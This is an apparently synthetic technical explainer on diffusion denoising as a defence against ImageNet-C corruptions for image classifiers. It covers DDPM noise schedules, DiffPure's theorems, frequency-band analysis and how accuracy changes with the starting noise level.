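# Diffusion Denoising as a Defence Against Common Image Corruptions, and the Choice of Starting Noise Level

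## What are common image corruptions, and how can a diffusion model undo them?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Common image corruptions are ordinary kinds of damage that can affect a picture before it reaches the classifier, such as grain from a sensor in poor light, blur from a moving camera, fog, and blocky artefacts from heavy JPEG compression. This damage isn't designed to cause mistakes, but it causes many because most classifiers learn from clean photographs and perform badly on anything else. People can recognise what is in a foggy or grainy picture without much trouble.

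One defence is diffusion denoising, which uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve and added independently to every pixel). The defence adds this noise to the damaged picture, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. The hope is that this also removes the damage. The user's main choice is how much noise to add. More noise erases more of the damage, but also more of the picture.

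### ImageNet-C and its measures

The usual yardstick is ImageNet-C, which comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, and wrote programs that imitate 15 types of damage in four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks, which bit errors can cause).
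- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (the camera moves quickly towards the object).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion that stretches or squeezes small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, 5 being the worst, so every photograph exists in 75 damaged versions. The programs also add some variation, such as a different fog cloud for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the set is meant to test how a classifier handles damage it was not trained on. The set leaves out occlusions, translations and rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out, and all of its damage is synthetic.

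The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice of label is right. Top-1 error is the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich also wanted a single number for all 15 types, and plain averaging has a drawback here: fog at a given severity is a harder test than a change in brightness. So they divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, an early and by now weak classifier. For a corruption type c, the corruption error is

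CE_c = (sum of the classifier's top-1 errors on c over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

ResNet-50, a standard network used in most experiments on this subject, has an mCE of 76.7, which means it makes more than three-quarters of AlexNet's errors on corrupted images. On clean images it makes only a little over half of AlexNet's errors, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also use the relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to the clean error. By that measure they found almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNets.

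Work on diffusion denoising mostly reports top-1 accuracy at severity 5, which can't be converted into mCE because mCE covers all five severities. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet-50's accuracy at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruption types, was 18.7%, compared with 76.6% on clean images.

### How a diffusion model works

Most later work on images builds on the formulation in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). It has a forward process, which adds noise by a fixed rule, and a reverse process, which uses a neural network trained to remove it.

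Start with a clean image x_0 and rescale its pixel values from the usual 0 to 255 so that they run from −1 to 1. At each timestep t, from 1 to 1,000, the forward process shrinks the image very slightly towards mid-grey and adds a little Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε

Here ε is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel, and β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t. The list of β_t values is called a noise schedule. Ho and colleagues use the linear schedule, in which β_t rises in a straight line from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last.

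Nobody has to run the steps one at a time. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so the whole chain up to step t collapses into a single formula:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

where ᾱ_t is the product (1−β_1)(1−β_2)…(1−β_t). The first term is the picture at reduced contrast, the second is the noise. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to about 0.00004, at which point the picture retains some 0.6% of its original contrast and the result is, for practical purposes, pure noise.

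Training uses this shortcut. One takes a clean image, picks a timestep at random, draws some noise ε, and mixes the two by the formula. The network ε_θ (θ stands for its weights) receives the noisy image and the timestep and has to say which noise went in. The training objective is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, timesteps and noise:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The same network handles all 1,000 timesteps. Ho and colleagues derived a training objective with a different weight for each timestep, then found that dropping the weights gave better images. They suggest that this makes the network concentrate on the harder cases with more noise. Training uses only clean images and Gaussian noise, without labels, so the defence relies on a network that was never trained to remove fog or blur.

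A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image. Put the network's output in place of ε in the forward formula, solve for x_0, and out comes the one-step estimate:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

This estimate is good when there is little noise. When there is a lot, many different clean images could have produced the same x_t. Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, its best estimate is roughly their average, which looks blurred.

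The stepwise reverse process gets round the blur by never committing to one estimate. To go from x_t to x_{t−1}, it computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1−β_t))·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + s_t·z

where z is new Gaussian noise and s_t sets its strength (s_t² = β_t works well, and the last step adds none). Underneath the algebra this is a weighted average of the current noisy image and the current one-step estimate, plus a little noise. At step 150 of the linear schedule the weights come to about 0.987 and 0.013, so each step moves the image only slightly towards the estimate, and the network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image. When Ho and colleagues watched the estimate over the course of generation from pure noise, large-scale features appeared first and details last.

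### Noise, denoise, classify

Generating a picture from nothing means starting the reverse process at step 1,000. The defence starts it part of the way up, from a noisy version of the picture it wants to repair:

1. Take the corrupted image and rescale its pixels to run from −1 to 1.
2. Choose a starting timestep t* and add noise in one go with the forward formula, using the corrupted image where the clean x_0 would normally stand.
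3. Run the reverse process from t* down to zero.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

The method depends on step 2. Write the corrupted image as the clean image x_0 plus some damage d. After noising, the diffusion model receives √ᾱ·x_0 + √ᾱ·d + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, with ᾱ taken at t*. If the noise is strong enough to bury the damage term, this input is hard to tell apart from an ordinary noisy clean image, which is the only kind of input the network was trained to handle, and the network produces a clean image that fits it. The same model works for every type of corruption, without retraining or being told the type. In this plain form of the procedure, the reverse process has no access to the original input after step 2, so the model has to invent whatever the noise has buried. Because both the noising and the denoising draw random numbers, the same photograph can come out slightly different each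 time.

Step 3 can be shortened by classifying the first one-step estimate. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, found that off-the-shelf classifiers were more accurate on these one-shot images than on images that had gone through all the steps. They suggest that the noisy image at t* already contains all the available information about the original, so further steps, each adding new noise, can only lose information. During those steps, the denoiser in effect has to decide what the object is while filling in the picture, which is the classifier's job. However, their test images were clean photographs with added Gaussian noise, so the results don't show whether the advantage holds for images also damaged by fog or blur.

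### A method built for a different threat

Most work on corruptions starts from DiffPure, the version of this procedure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), which was designed to defend against adversarial attacks. An adversarial example is an image with a small added perturbation, found by searching for changes that make a particular classifier go wrong. The perturbation is usually too small for people to notice. Carlini and colleagues note that classifiers often fall to near 0% accuracy when the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) is at most 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each colour value by about a third of one grey level out of 255.

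Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy on corruptions that occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small budget, tailored to that classifier. Improving one does not reliably improve the other. Networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks, according to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still helped substantially against common perturbations.

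Common corruptions differ from adversarial attacks in two ways that matter for DiffPure, size and colour. An attack is faint and fine-grained, so a modest amount of noise covers it, while severe fog visibly changes most of the image. Gao and colleagues, who use DiffPure as a baseline, likewise note that corruptions are unlike the norm-bounded attacks it was designed for. Nie and colleagues list colour-related corruptions among the things their method, DiffPure, cannot handle, because diffusion models are sensitive to image colour.

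DiffPure's reverse process is also random. Nie and colleagues compared it with a deterministic version on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Without the randomness, accuracy under attack dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%. They attribute the drop to attackers finding a predictable defence easier to exploit. Corruptions such as fog do not adapt to the defence, so there is less reason to think that the random steps help against them, and some of DiffPure's design may be irrelevant to corruptions.

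### From timestep to noise level

Papers give the starting timestep in several ways. Nie and colleagues treat time as continuous from 0 to 1 and report t* = 0.15 for ImageNet and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 in their main tests. They solve the reverse process in increments of 0.001, so t* = 0.15 means 150 steps, and Gao and colleagues list DiffPure's setting as t = 150. A third convention comes from shortened schedules. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a suitably trained model can generate good images in as few as 50 steps by skipping most of the timesteps. If the 50 steps are evenly spaced, each covers 20 of the original 1,000, so step 25 of 50 is t* = 500. In general, the original timestep is the step number divided by the number of steps in the short schedule, multiplied by 1,000.

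Even on a common scale, a timestep is only an index into a noise schedule, and schedules differ. What the image actually undergoes is the starting noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise relative to the picture. Dividing the forward formula by √ᾱ_t restores the picture to full contrast and leaves x_0 + σ·ε, with

σ = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t)

Carlini and colleagues use this relation in reverse, fixing σ first and then looking up the timestep that produces it. Since timesteps are whole numbers, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) picks the one whose noise level is closest to the target. These values of σ assume pixels from −1 to 1. Many robustness papers use pixels from 0 to 1, where the same noise has half the σ.

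The main alternative to the linear schedule is the cosine schedule of Nichol and Dhariwal, in which ᾱ_t is very nearly cos²(((t/T + 0.008)/1.008)·π/2), with T the total number of steps. They introduced it because the last quarter of the linear schedule is almost pure noise; a model trained on that schedule lost little quality when they skipped up to a fifth of the reverse process. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the same diagnosis, that the linear schedule discards the signal faster than it needs to. Working both formulas through for 1,000 steps gives:

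| t* as a fraction | Step of 1,000 | σ, linear schedule | The same in grey levels (of 255) | σ, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.34 | 43 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.52 | 66 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 1.23 | 157 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 3.42 | 437 | 1.01 |

Step 300 on the cosine schedule adds the same amount of noise as step 150 on the linear one, so comparing two papers by timestep alone can be badly misleading. DiffPure uses the linear schedule by default, so its ImageNet setting corresponds to σ ≈ 0.52.

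At that level ᾱ is 0.788. The picture keeps 89% of its contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 66 grey levels, about the same as the natural spread of pixel values in a photograph. It looks like a very grainy photograph taken in the dark. Fur, foliage and small lettering are lost, but the object and its outline are still clear. The attacks that Nie and colleagues faced on ImageNet could change each pixel value by at most 4 grey levels, so the noise's standard deviation is more than sixteen times the largest change an attacker could make.

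At t* = 500, ᾱ is 0.079, so the picture keeps 28% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation σ more than three times the faded picture's range from mid-grey to white. The result looks like television static at first glance, but large patches of light and dark still show through because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and averages out over an area. Averaging over a block of 16×16 pixels reduces σ sixteenfold, to about 0.2 of the range from mid-grey to white.

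*Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022) offers a rough scale based on the signal-to-noise ratio, 1/σ². It hypothesises that the model only cleans up leftover noise when the ratio is above 1, supplies the content that people recognise when it is between 1 and 0.01, and determines only coarse features, such as the overall colour layout, when it is below 0.01. On the linear schedule, step 150 has a ratio of 3.7, which is in the clean-up range, and step 500 has a ratio of 0.085, which is well inside the range where the model supplies content. Ho and colleagues noised photographs of faces to step 500, ran the reverse process and got high-quality reconstructions. This is encouraging, but their model had trained only on faces. A model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes could plausibly draw many more things when starting from the same amount of noise.

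## Why does the starting noise level decide both what is removed and what is lost?

Nie and colleagues express the trade-off between erasing the damage and keeping the picture in two theorems about DiffPure. One describes how the noise covers the damage, and the other gives a limit on how far the result can be from the original picture.

### DiffPure's two theorems

Let p be the probability distribution of clean images and q the distribution of damaged ones. The forward process turns them into p_t and q_t at time t, which runs from 0 to 1 in this formulation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL(p_t‖q_t), measures how different the two are. It is the average of log(p_t(x)/q_t(x)) over images x drawn from p_t, and it equals zero only when the distributions coincide. The first theorem is

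∂D_KL(p_t‖q_t)/∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. So adding noise always brings the noised clean images and the noised damaged images closer together. The proof assumes that both densities are smooth and die away quickly at the extremes. It shows that the slope is −½·β(t)·D_F(p_t‖q_t), where β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise and D_F, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared difference between the gradients of log p_t and log q_t. Neither factor can be negative, so the divergence can't rise.

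Running the same random procedure on two distributions can't increase their KL divergence either, and an ideal reverse process would turn p_t back into p. If it starts from q_t instead, and q_t is close to p_t, the distribution of its outputs should be close to that of clean photographs. But the theorem applies only to the distribution, so a purifier could satisfy it while turning every foggy bus into a crisp photograph of something else.

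The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies when p is photographs of cats and q is photographs of dogs. Adding noise therefore removes the difference between the classes as well as the damage, and the theorem doesn't determine which disappears first.

It also doesn't give a useful estimate of how quickly noise reduces the divergence. If a picture and its damaged copy are a Euclidean distance Δ apart, their divergence after noising is Δ²/(2σ²). Changing every value of a 256×256 colour image by four grey levels gives Δ ≈ 14 (with pixels from −1 to 1), so at DiffPure's ImageNet setting of σ = 0.52 the divergence is still about 360. The two images would be hard to tell apart only if the divergence were well below 1. The noise is much larger than the change in each value, but someone who knew the exact pattern of changes could still detect it by combining the evidence from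 nearly 200,000 values. The defence therefore relies on the diffusion model not knowing the pattern, as well as on the noise.

The second theorem concerns individual images. Let x be the clean image, d the damage, x̂ the purified result and ‖·‖ Euclidean length. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + √(e^{2γ(t\*)} − 1)·C_δ + γ(t\*)·C_s

The remaining symbols are:

- γ(t\*), half the integral of β(t) from 0 to t\*, which measures the total noise added.
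- C_δ = √(2N + 4√(N·log(1/δ)) + 4·log(1/δ)), where N is the number of colour values in the image.
- C_s, twice the greatest length that the network's score can have. The score is an estimate of the gradient of log p_t, and it equals the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by the noise's standard deviation.

The square root equals the starting noise level σ, because ᾱ = e^{−2γ(t\*)} at t\* and therefore e^{2γ(t\*)} − 1 = (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ = σ². The last term also depends only on σ, because γ(t\*) = ½·log(1+σ²). Both terms grow with t\*, and Nie and colleagues conclude that t\* must be small enough to keep the picture recognisable.

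The bound is very loose because the proof treats the network's output as an extra error. It splits the reverse process into one part that rescales the image and adds fresh noise, and another that uses the network's output. The first part leaves an error of d + σ(ε₁ + ε₂), where ε₁ is the noise from the forward process and ε₂ is the noise from the reverse process. The proof then adds the network's largest possible contribution to this error, even though the network's purpose is to cancel that noise.

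For a 256×256 colour image at σ = 0.52 and δ = 0.05, the middle term alone is about 327. Two unrelated photographs, each with a pixel spread of about 0.52, are typically about that far apart, so at DiffPure's own setting the theorem doesn't rule out that the output is a completely different picture. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a rise in that limit doesn't prove that the actual distance rises.

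The damage term ‖d‖ doesn't shrink as t\* grows, so the second theorem's bound is lowest at t\* = 0, where the "purified" image is just the damaged one. Nie and colleagues argue for a "sweet spot" for t\* by considering both theorems together. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't derive the best value. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) calls the two demands on t\* contradictory, so it puts more noise on the regions that the classifier attends to most. *NADD* (2026) also treats this trade-off as what limits existing purifiers.

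### A worked example by frequency band

We can calculate the effect of the noise level with a simpler model that splits an image into frequency bands, from slow changes across the whole frame (broad shapes and shading) to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels (fine texture). In photographs, the slow bands hold far more power than the fast ones. Let X be one coefficient in a band, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance S, the band's signal power. After we add noise and restore the contrast, the denoiser receives Y = X + σε, where ε has variance 1.

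Suppose the denoiser can only multiply Y by a constant w. Its mean squared error is (1−w)²·S + w²·σ², and the w that minimises it is

w = S/(S + σ²)

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) uses the same set-up with S = 1 as its first example. If damage D is added to the band, the denoiser does not account for it and returns w·(X + D + σε), so the picture and the damage shrink by the same factor.

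| Band | Signal power S | Share kept at σ = 0.52 (step 150) | Share kept at σ = 3.4 (step 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shapes and shading | 100 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Middling detail | 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Fine texture | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

A band loses half its content when σ² = S. On the linear schedule this happens at about step 30 for the fine band, step 260 for the middle band and step 680 for the coarse band. So the starting noise level acts as a cut-off that moves from fine to coarse as t\* rises.

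Denoising never improves the ratio of damage to picture within a single band. It helps by discarding bands that contain more damage than picture. Suppose grainy noise adds a power of 0.1 to every band. In the fine band, that is ten times the picture's power, and σ = 0.52 cuts both to 4% of their amplitude, which removes much more grain than picture. In the broad band, the same grain has a thousandth of the picture's power, so leaving it there does little harm. Removing grain therefore loses little of the picture, because the picture has little power in the bands where grain dominates.

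Fog, by contrast, changes slowly across the image, so it falls in the frequency bands where the image itself is strongest, and the denoiser keeps nearly everything in those bands. At step 500 (σ = 3.4), the noise typically shifts the average of one colour channel of a 256×256 image by less than two grey levels. Fog that raises the brightness by only 10 grey levels is about six times larger than that, so the excess brightness is still detectable. Fog also lowers the contrast, which a multiplier below 1 can't restore. The same reasoning fits the weakness against colour-related damage that Nie and colleagues report, since a colour cast also changes slowly across the image.

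Deliberate perturbations show a similar pattern. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes protecting photographs from AI editing tools with a perturbation that has very little high-frequency content. In its tests, seven purification methods defeated every rival protection, but BlurGuard's held up against all seven, and purification sometimes strengthened it.

The toy model is inaccurate partly because it treats every coefficient separately, whereas a real diffusion model recognises structure. A sharp outline lines up many fine-scale coefficients, so the network can detect it under noise that would hide any one of them. This is why objects keep clear edges at σ = 0.52 even though the table lists fine texture as lost. It can also weaken the defence by preserving frost crystals and large snowflakes, which have sharp outlines too.

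Blur is a worse fit because it removes detail instead of adding something. In the toy model, a blurred band contains h·X, with h below 1, and the denoiser makes it fainter still. A real diffusion model can do better when the blur affects only bands that the noise buries anyway. The noised blurred picture and the noised sharp one are then almost the same input, and the model generates new sharp detail for both. Heavier blur also affects bands that remain visible, so the model receives a smooth image. It may preserve the blur as part of the scene, since its training photographs include plenty of out-of-focus backgrounds. *NAPPure* (2025) describes purification as assuming that perturbed images lie off the data manifold, the set of natural-looking images, but a softly blurred photograph may well lie on it.

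### Returning an average or drawing a sample

The toy denoiser is also limited because, like the one-step estimate, it returns an average of the clean pictures that fit the noisy input, weighted by probability. Blau and Michaeli illustrate this with a number that can only be −1, 0 or 1, hidden by noise with a standard deviation of 1. The guess that minimises the expected squared error can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, including values the number never takes. In an experiment with sheets of 100 small tiles, most showing handwritten digits and some blank, the averaged reconstructions were blurry. Choosing the single most probable image didn't solve the problem, because it returned more and more blank tiles as the noise rose.

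The alternative is to draw one of the plausible pictures at random, in proportion to its probability. The full reverse process does roughly this. In the band example, a sampler takes the average w·Y and adds random variation with variance Sσ²/(S+σ²), which is the uncertainty that remains. This restores the band's full power S, so it looks natural again, but its correlation with the original band is S/(S+σ²), the same share as in the table. At σ = 3.4 the middling detail has its natural strength but a correlation of only 0.08 with the detail in the photograph, so nearly all of it comes from the model.

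Sampling reduces pixel accuracy. Blau and Michaeli prove that a perfect sampler has exactly twice the mean squared error of the average, which lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy) by 3 dB. Pfaff, Wagner and colleagues measured the loss on magnetic resonance brain scans in *No-New-Denoiser*. They trained diffusion models in ten configurations on simulated scans and started the reverse process at the timestep that matched each image's noise. The one-step estimate always had a higher PSNR than full random sampling, which lost between 3.4 and 5.4 dB at the lower noise levels and 3.0 dB on real scans. The loss was therefore at least as large as the theorem predicts and often larger, presumably because the networks' small errors add up over many steps. The sampled scans also contained structures that weren't in the originals, which is a serious problem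 for diagnosis.

Neither option is clearly better for a classifier, because an averaged image lacks the texture that the classifier learned from and a sampled image may have texture that belongs to a different object. Carlini and colleagues found an advantage for one-shot images, which suggests that invented detail can be the greater problem, at least for clean photographs with added Gaussian noise.

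A third option is to draw several samples, classify each one and take a vote. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, ran a diffusion purifier on undamaged photographs that contained text and had a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) read the results. With a single draw, accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points on average. With the most common answer over 20 draws, it fell by 4.0 points, or by 5.9 on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The draws disagreed on some inputs, as one would expect if the model was guessing at small letters that the noise had hidden. Voting can't bring back the letters, but it favours the reading that the surviving evidence supports best. It also multiplies the computation by the number of draws.

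### Realism, faithfulness and distortion

The choice between averaging and sampling is one case of a general limit. Blau and Michaeli distinguish distortion, the average difference between a restored image and its original, from perceptual quality, which is how closely the restored images as a group match the distribution of natural ones. They define P(D) as the smallest possible mismatch with natural images when average distortion is at most D. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that the curve is convex if the measure of mismatch is convex. This holds for any measure of distortion, including measures based on a neural network's features. Close to the limit, a method can reduce distortion only by producing less natural images. Near either end of the curve, a small gain in accuracy or naturalness requires a large loss in the other.

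That limit applies to a fixed input, so it describes the choices open to a denoiser once t\* is chosen. Raising t\* changes the input, which moves the whole curve. In the Gaussian example, the trade-off becomes more severe as the noise grows. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension to data compression that adds a limit on the number of bits as a third quantity. The starting noise level can be thought of in a similar way, because a coefficient with signal power S passes ½·log₂(1+S/σ²) bits through the noise. Between σ = 0.52 and σ = 3.4, the broad band drops from 4.3 bits per coefficient to 1.6 and the middling band from 1.1 to 0.06, and the model can only fill in the lost information with typical content.

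*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) found the same trade-off in image editing before DiffPure. It turned crude paintings into realistic photographs by adding noise and running the reverse process from an intermediate time t₀. In tests on paintings made of coarse coloured strokes, raising t₀ made the results more realistic, measured by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, but less faithful, measured by squared pixel distance from the painting. Values of t₀ from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well. On the linear schedule, these correspond to σ from about 1.2 to 6, far above DiffPure's 0.52. The difference makes sense because a stroke painting is much further from a photograph than an image with a faint attack on it.

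Meng and colleagues also prove a bound that resembles DiffPure's second theorem, for a version of the forward process that adds noise without fading the picture. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the input and the output is at most

σ²·(C·σ² + N + 2√(N·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ))

where C limits the squared length of the network's score. The distance here runs from the *input*, whereas DiffPure's theorem measures from the clean original, and this changes what the bound is good for. At a low σ the output can't travel far. If the input is a long way from any realistic image, a small amount of noise can't get it there. Meng and colleagues give the example of an entirely white input, for which even the nearest realistic picture is distant and only a large t₀ will do. The same argument sets a minimum noise level for severe corruptions. Clean photographs are a long way from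 a heavily fogged one, and a t\* chosen for faint attacks may not let the process reach them.

In image editing, the user wants the output to stay close to the input. When removing corruption, the input is damaged, so the output should instead be close to the original, which is unavailable. Raising t\* lets the output differ more from the damaged input. At first this can bring it closer to the original by removing damage, but beyond some point the output moves away from the original because the model invents more of the content. That point depends on how large the damage is and which frequency bands it occupies, so a single t\* is unlikely to suit grain and fog equally well.

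### What purification does to a small perturbation

Recent studies have tested parts of this theory experimentally. Nearly all used adversarial perturbations and none used ImageNet-C, so they show how the mechanism behaves but aren't results about common corruptions.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether purification brings images closer to the originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with changes of at most 8 grey levels per value, purified them from step 100, and measured the Euclidean distance to the clean images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Purification increased this distance from about 1.1 to 3.6 and reduced a measure of structural similarity, so the images also became perceptually less like the originals. As a group, however, the purified images moved closer to the clean ones in their overall statistics. The theory predicts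 that the distributions converge, as in DiffPure's first theorem, while individual images drift from their originals.

The drift is also consistent with purification adding an error that barely depends on the damage. Random noise of up to 8 grey levels gave the same final distance of 3.6, so that figure seems to be the error from starting at step 100. The middle term of DiffPure's second theorem allows more than 13 on this scale, so it is a loose bound. But when Liu and Wei added random noise of up to 32, 64 and 128 grey levels, purification reduced the distance from 4.0 to 3.8, from 8.0 to 5.3 and from 16.1 to 9.3. So purification brings an image nearer to its original only when the damage exceeds the error that purification adds. Severe corruptions often are that large, but independent random noise is the easiest kind for a denoiser to remove, so these figures are weak evidence about fog.

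Liu and Wei then separated the effect of the damage from the effect of the model's randomness. When they fixed the random draws, faintly perturbed copies of one picture ended up about a quarter as far from their common centre as they had started. When the draws varied, the outputs for the same picture were more than three times as spread out as the perturbed inputs. They calculate that the model's randomness contributed about 170 times as much variation as the perturbations did. For faint damage, invented detail therefore changes the picture much more than the remaining damage does.

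How much a perturbation shrinks depends on the starting timestep, as the band example would suggest. The surviving share of a random perturbation was 0.55 at step 10, 0.30 at step 50, 0.23 at step 100, and 0.19 at both step 200 and step 300. Low starting steps remove the fine-scale part, and the remainder probably sits in bands where the picture is strong. Starting beyond step 200 removed almost no more of the perturbation, while accuracy on clean images kept falling.

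Perturbations that an attacker had optimised through the purifier shrank far less, to between 0.80 and 0.99 of their original size at step 100. This supports an objection by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, to the usual explanation of DiffPure, which is that the forward noise removes the attack. If that were right, a purifier should stay robust even when the attacker knows the forward noise. In their tests, a version with a random reverse process kept much of its robustness under this condition, while one with a deterministic reverse process lost nearly all of it. Both failed once the attacker knew every random draw. Liu and colleagues conclude that DiffPure works mostly by being unpredictable and that its ability to remove adversarial perturbations can be weak.

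Since fog doesn't adapt to the defence, DiffPure's success against attacks is poor evidence that it will remove corruptions. On the other hand, fog and grain aren't optimised to survive the purifier, and the random perturbations in Liu and Wei's tests did shrink to a quarter of their original size. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers and found, consistent with the distance measurements, that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely return the image to its original state.

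*When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* reports an experiment in which a clean image and its attacked copy went through the reverse process with identical random draws. The gap between them grew during the early reverse steps, which are the noisiest, and partly closed towards the end. Perturbations injected at early steps also tended to change the final image more than those injected later.

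DiffPure's first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares whole distributions under the forward process, not pairs of images in the reverse process. The pattern also fits Ho and colleagues' observation that large features form first and details last. A small change before the layout is settled can lead to a different picture, while a late one alters only the texture. Raising t\* adds more of these sensitive early steps. Damping the early steps changed the balance between preserving clean images and recovering attacked ones, so even with t\* fixed, how the model takes its first few steps affects how much of the picture survives.

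## What happens to accuracy as the starting noise level rises?

Accuracy on undamaged images falls as the starting noise level rises, while accuracy on damaged images can rise before it falls. The best starting level depends on the damage, the images and the classifier.

### The cost on undamaged images

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, measured this loss of accuracy at high noise levels. They noised and denoised ImageNet's clean validation images from six starting timesteps, then classified the results with unchanged Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B models. For denoising they used DDA, the method from *Back to the Source*, which pulls the image towards the coarse structure of the input at each reverse step.

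| t* | σ (linear schedule) | Swin-B accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt-B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| 600 | 6.1 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| 700 | 12 | 55.7 | 60.3 |
| 800 | 25 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| 900 | 59 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | over 150 | 38.5 | 41.5 |

The classifiers lose 21.8 and 18.8 percentage points of accuracy at t\* = 500, and more than 40 at t\* = 1,000. Noising and denoising without guidance would do worse. At t\* = 1,000 the noised image keeps less than 1% of its contrast, so Swin-B's 38.5% accuracy must come almost entirely from the guidance. Without it, the model would generate an unrelated image, and accuracy should be close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

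In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) found a similar drop in accuracy when they ran DDA on clean ImageNet images. ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 58.1%, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, from 83.7% to 67.4%.

Clean accuracy falls much less at the noise levels DiffPure uses. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, ran unguided denoising from step 150 on three samples of 512 ImageNet images. Average clean accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 (from 76.7% to 70.1%), 4.5 for ViT-B/16 and 5.7 for Swin-B. The paper reports these drops as 8.62%, 5.60% and 6.79%, which are relative to each classifier's original accuracy.

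They also tried steps 100 and 125, on a different sample of 512 images. ResNet-50 lost 5.1 points at step 100 and 5.5 at step 125, a difference of two images. ViT-B/16 lost more at step 100 (3.3 points) than at step 125 (2.5), and Swin-B lost more at step 125 than it had at step 150 on the other samples. These samples are too small to rank three such similar settings, but the results suggest that accuracy already falls by several points at step 100.

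On the full ImageNet test set, Nie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67.8% for ResNet-50 after unguided denoising from step 150, about 8 points below normal. Moving from step 150 to step 500 therefore increases this classifier's accuracy loss on clean images from 7 or 8 points to about 18, even with the benefit of guidance at step 500.

### The gain on damaged images

Nie and colleagues varied t\* for unguided DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Clean accuracy fell with every increase in t\*, while accuracy under each of three adversarial attacks rose and then fell. In one comparison, moving from step 75 to step 100 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under attack from 77.4% to 81.4%.

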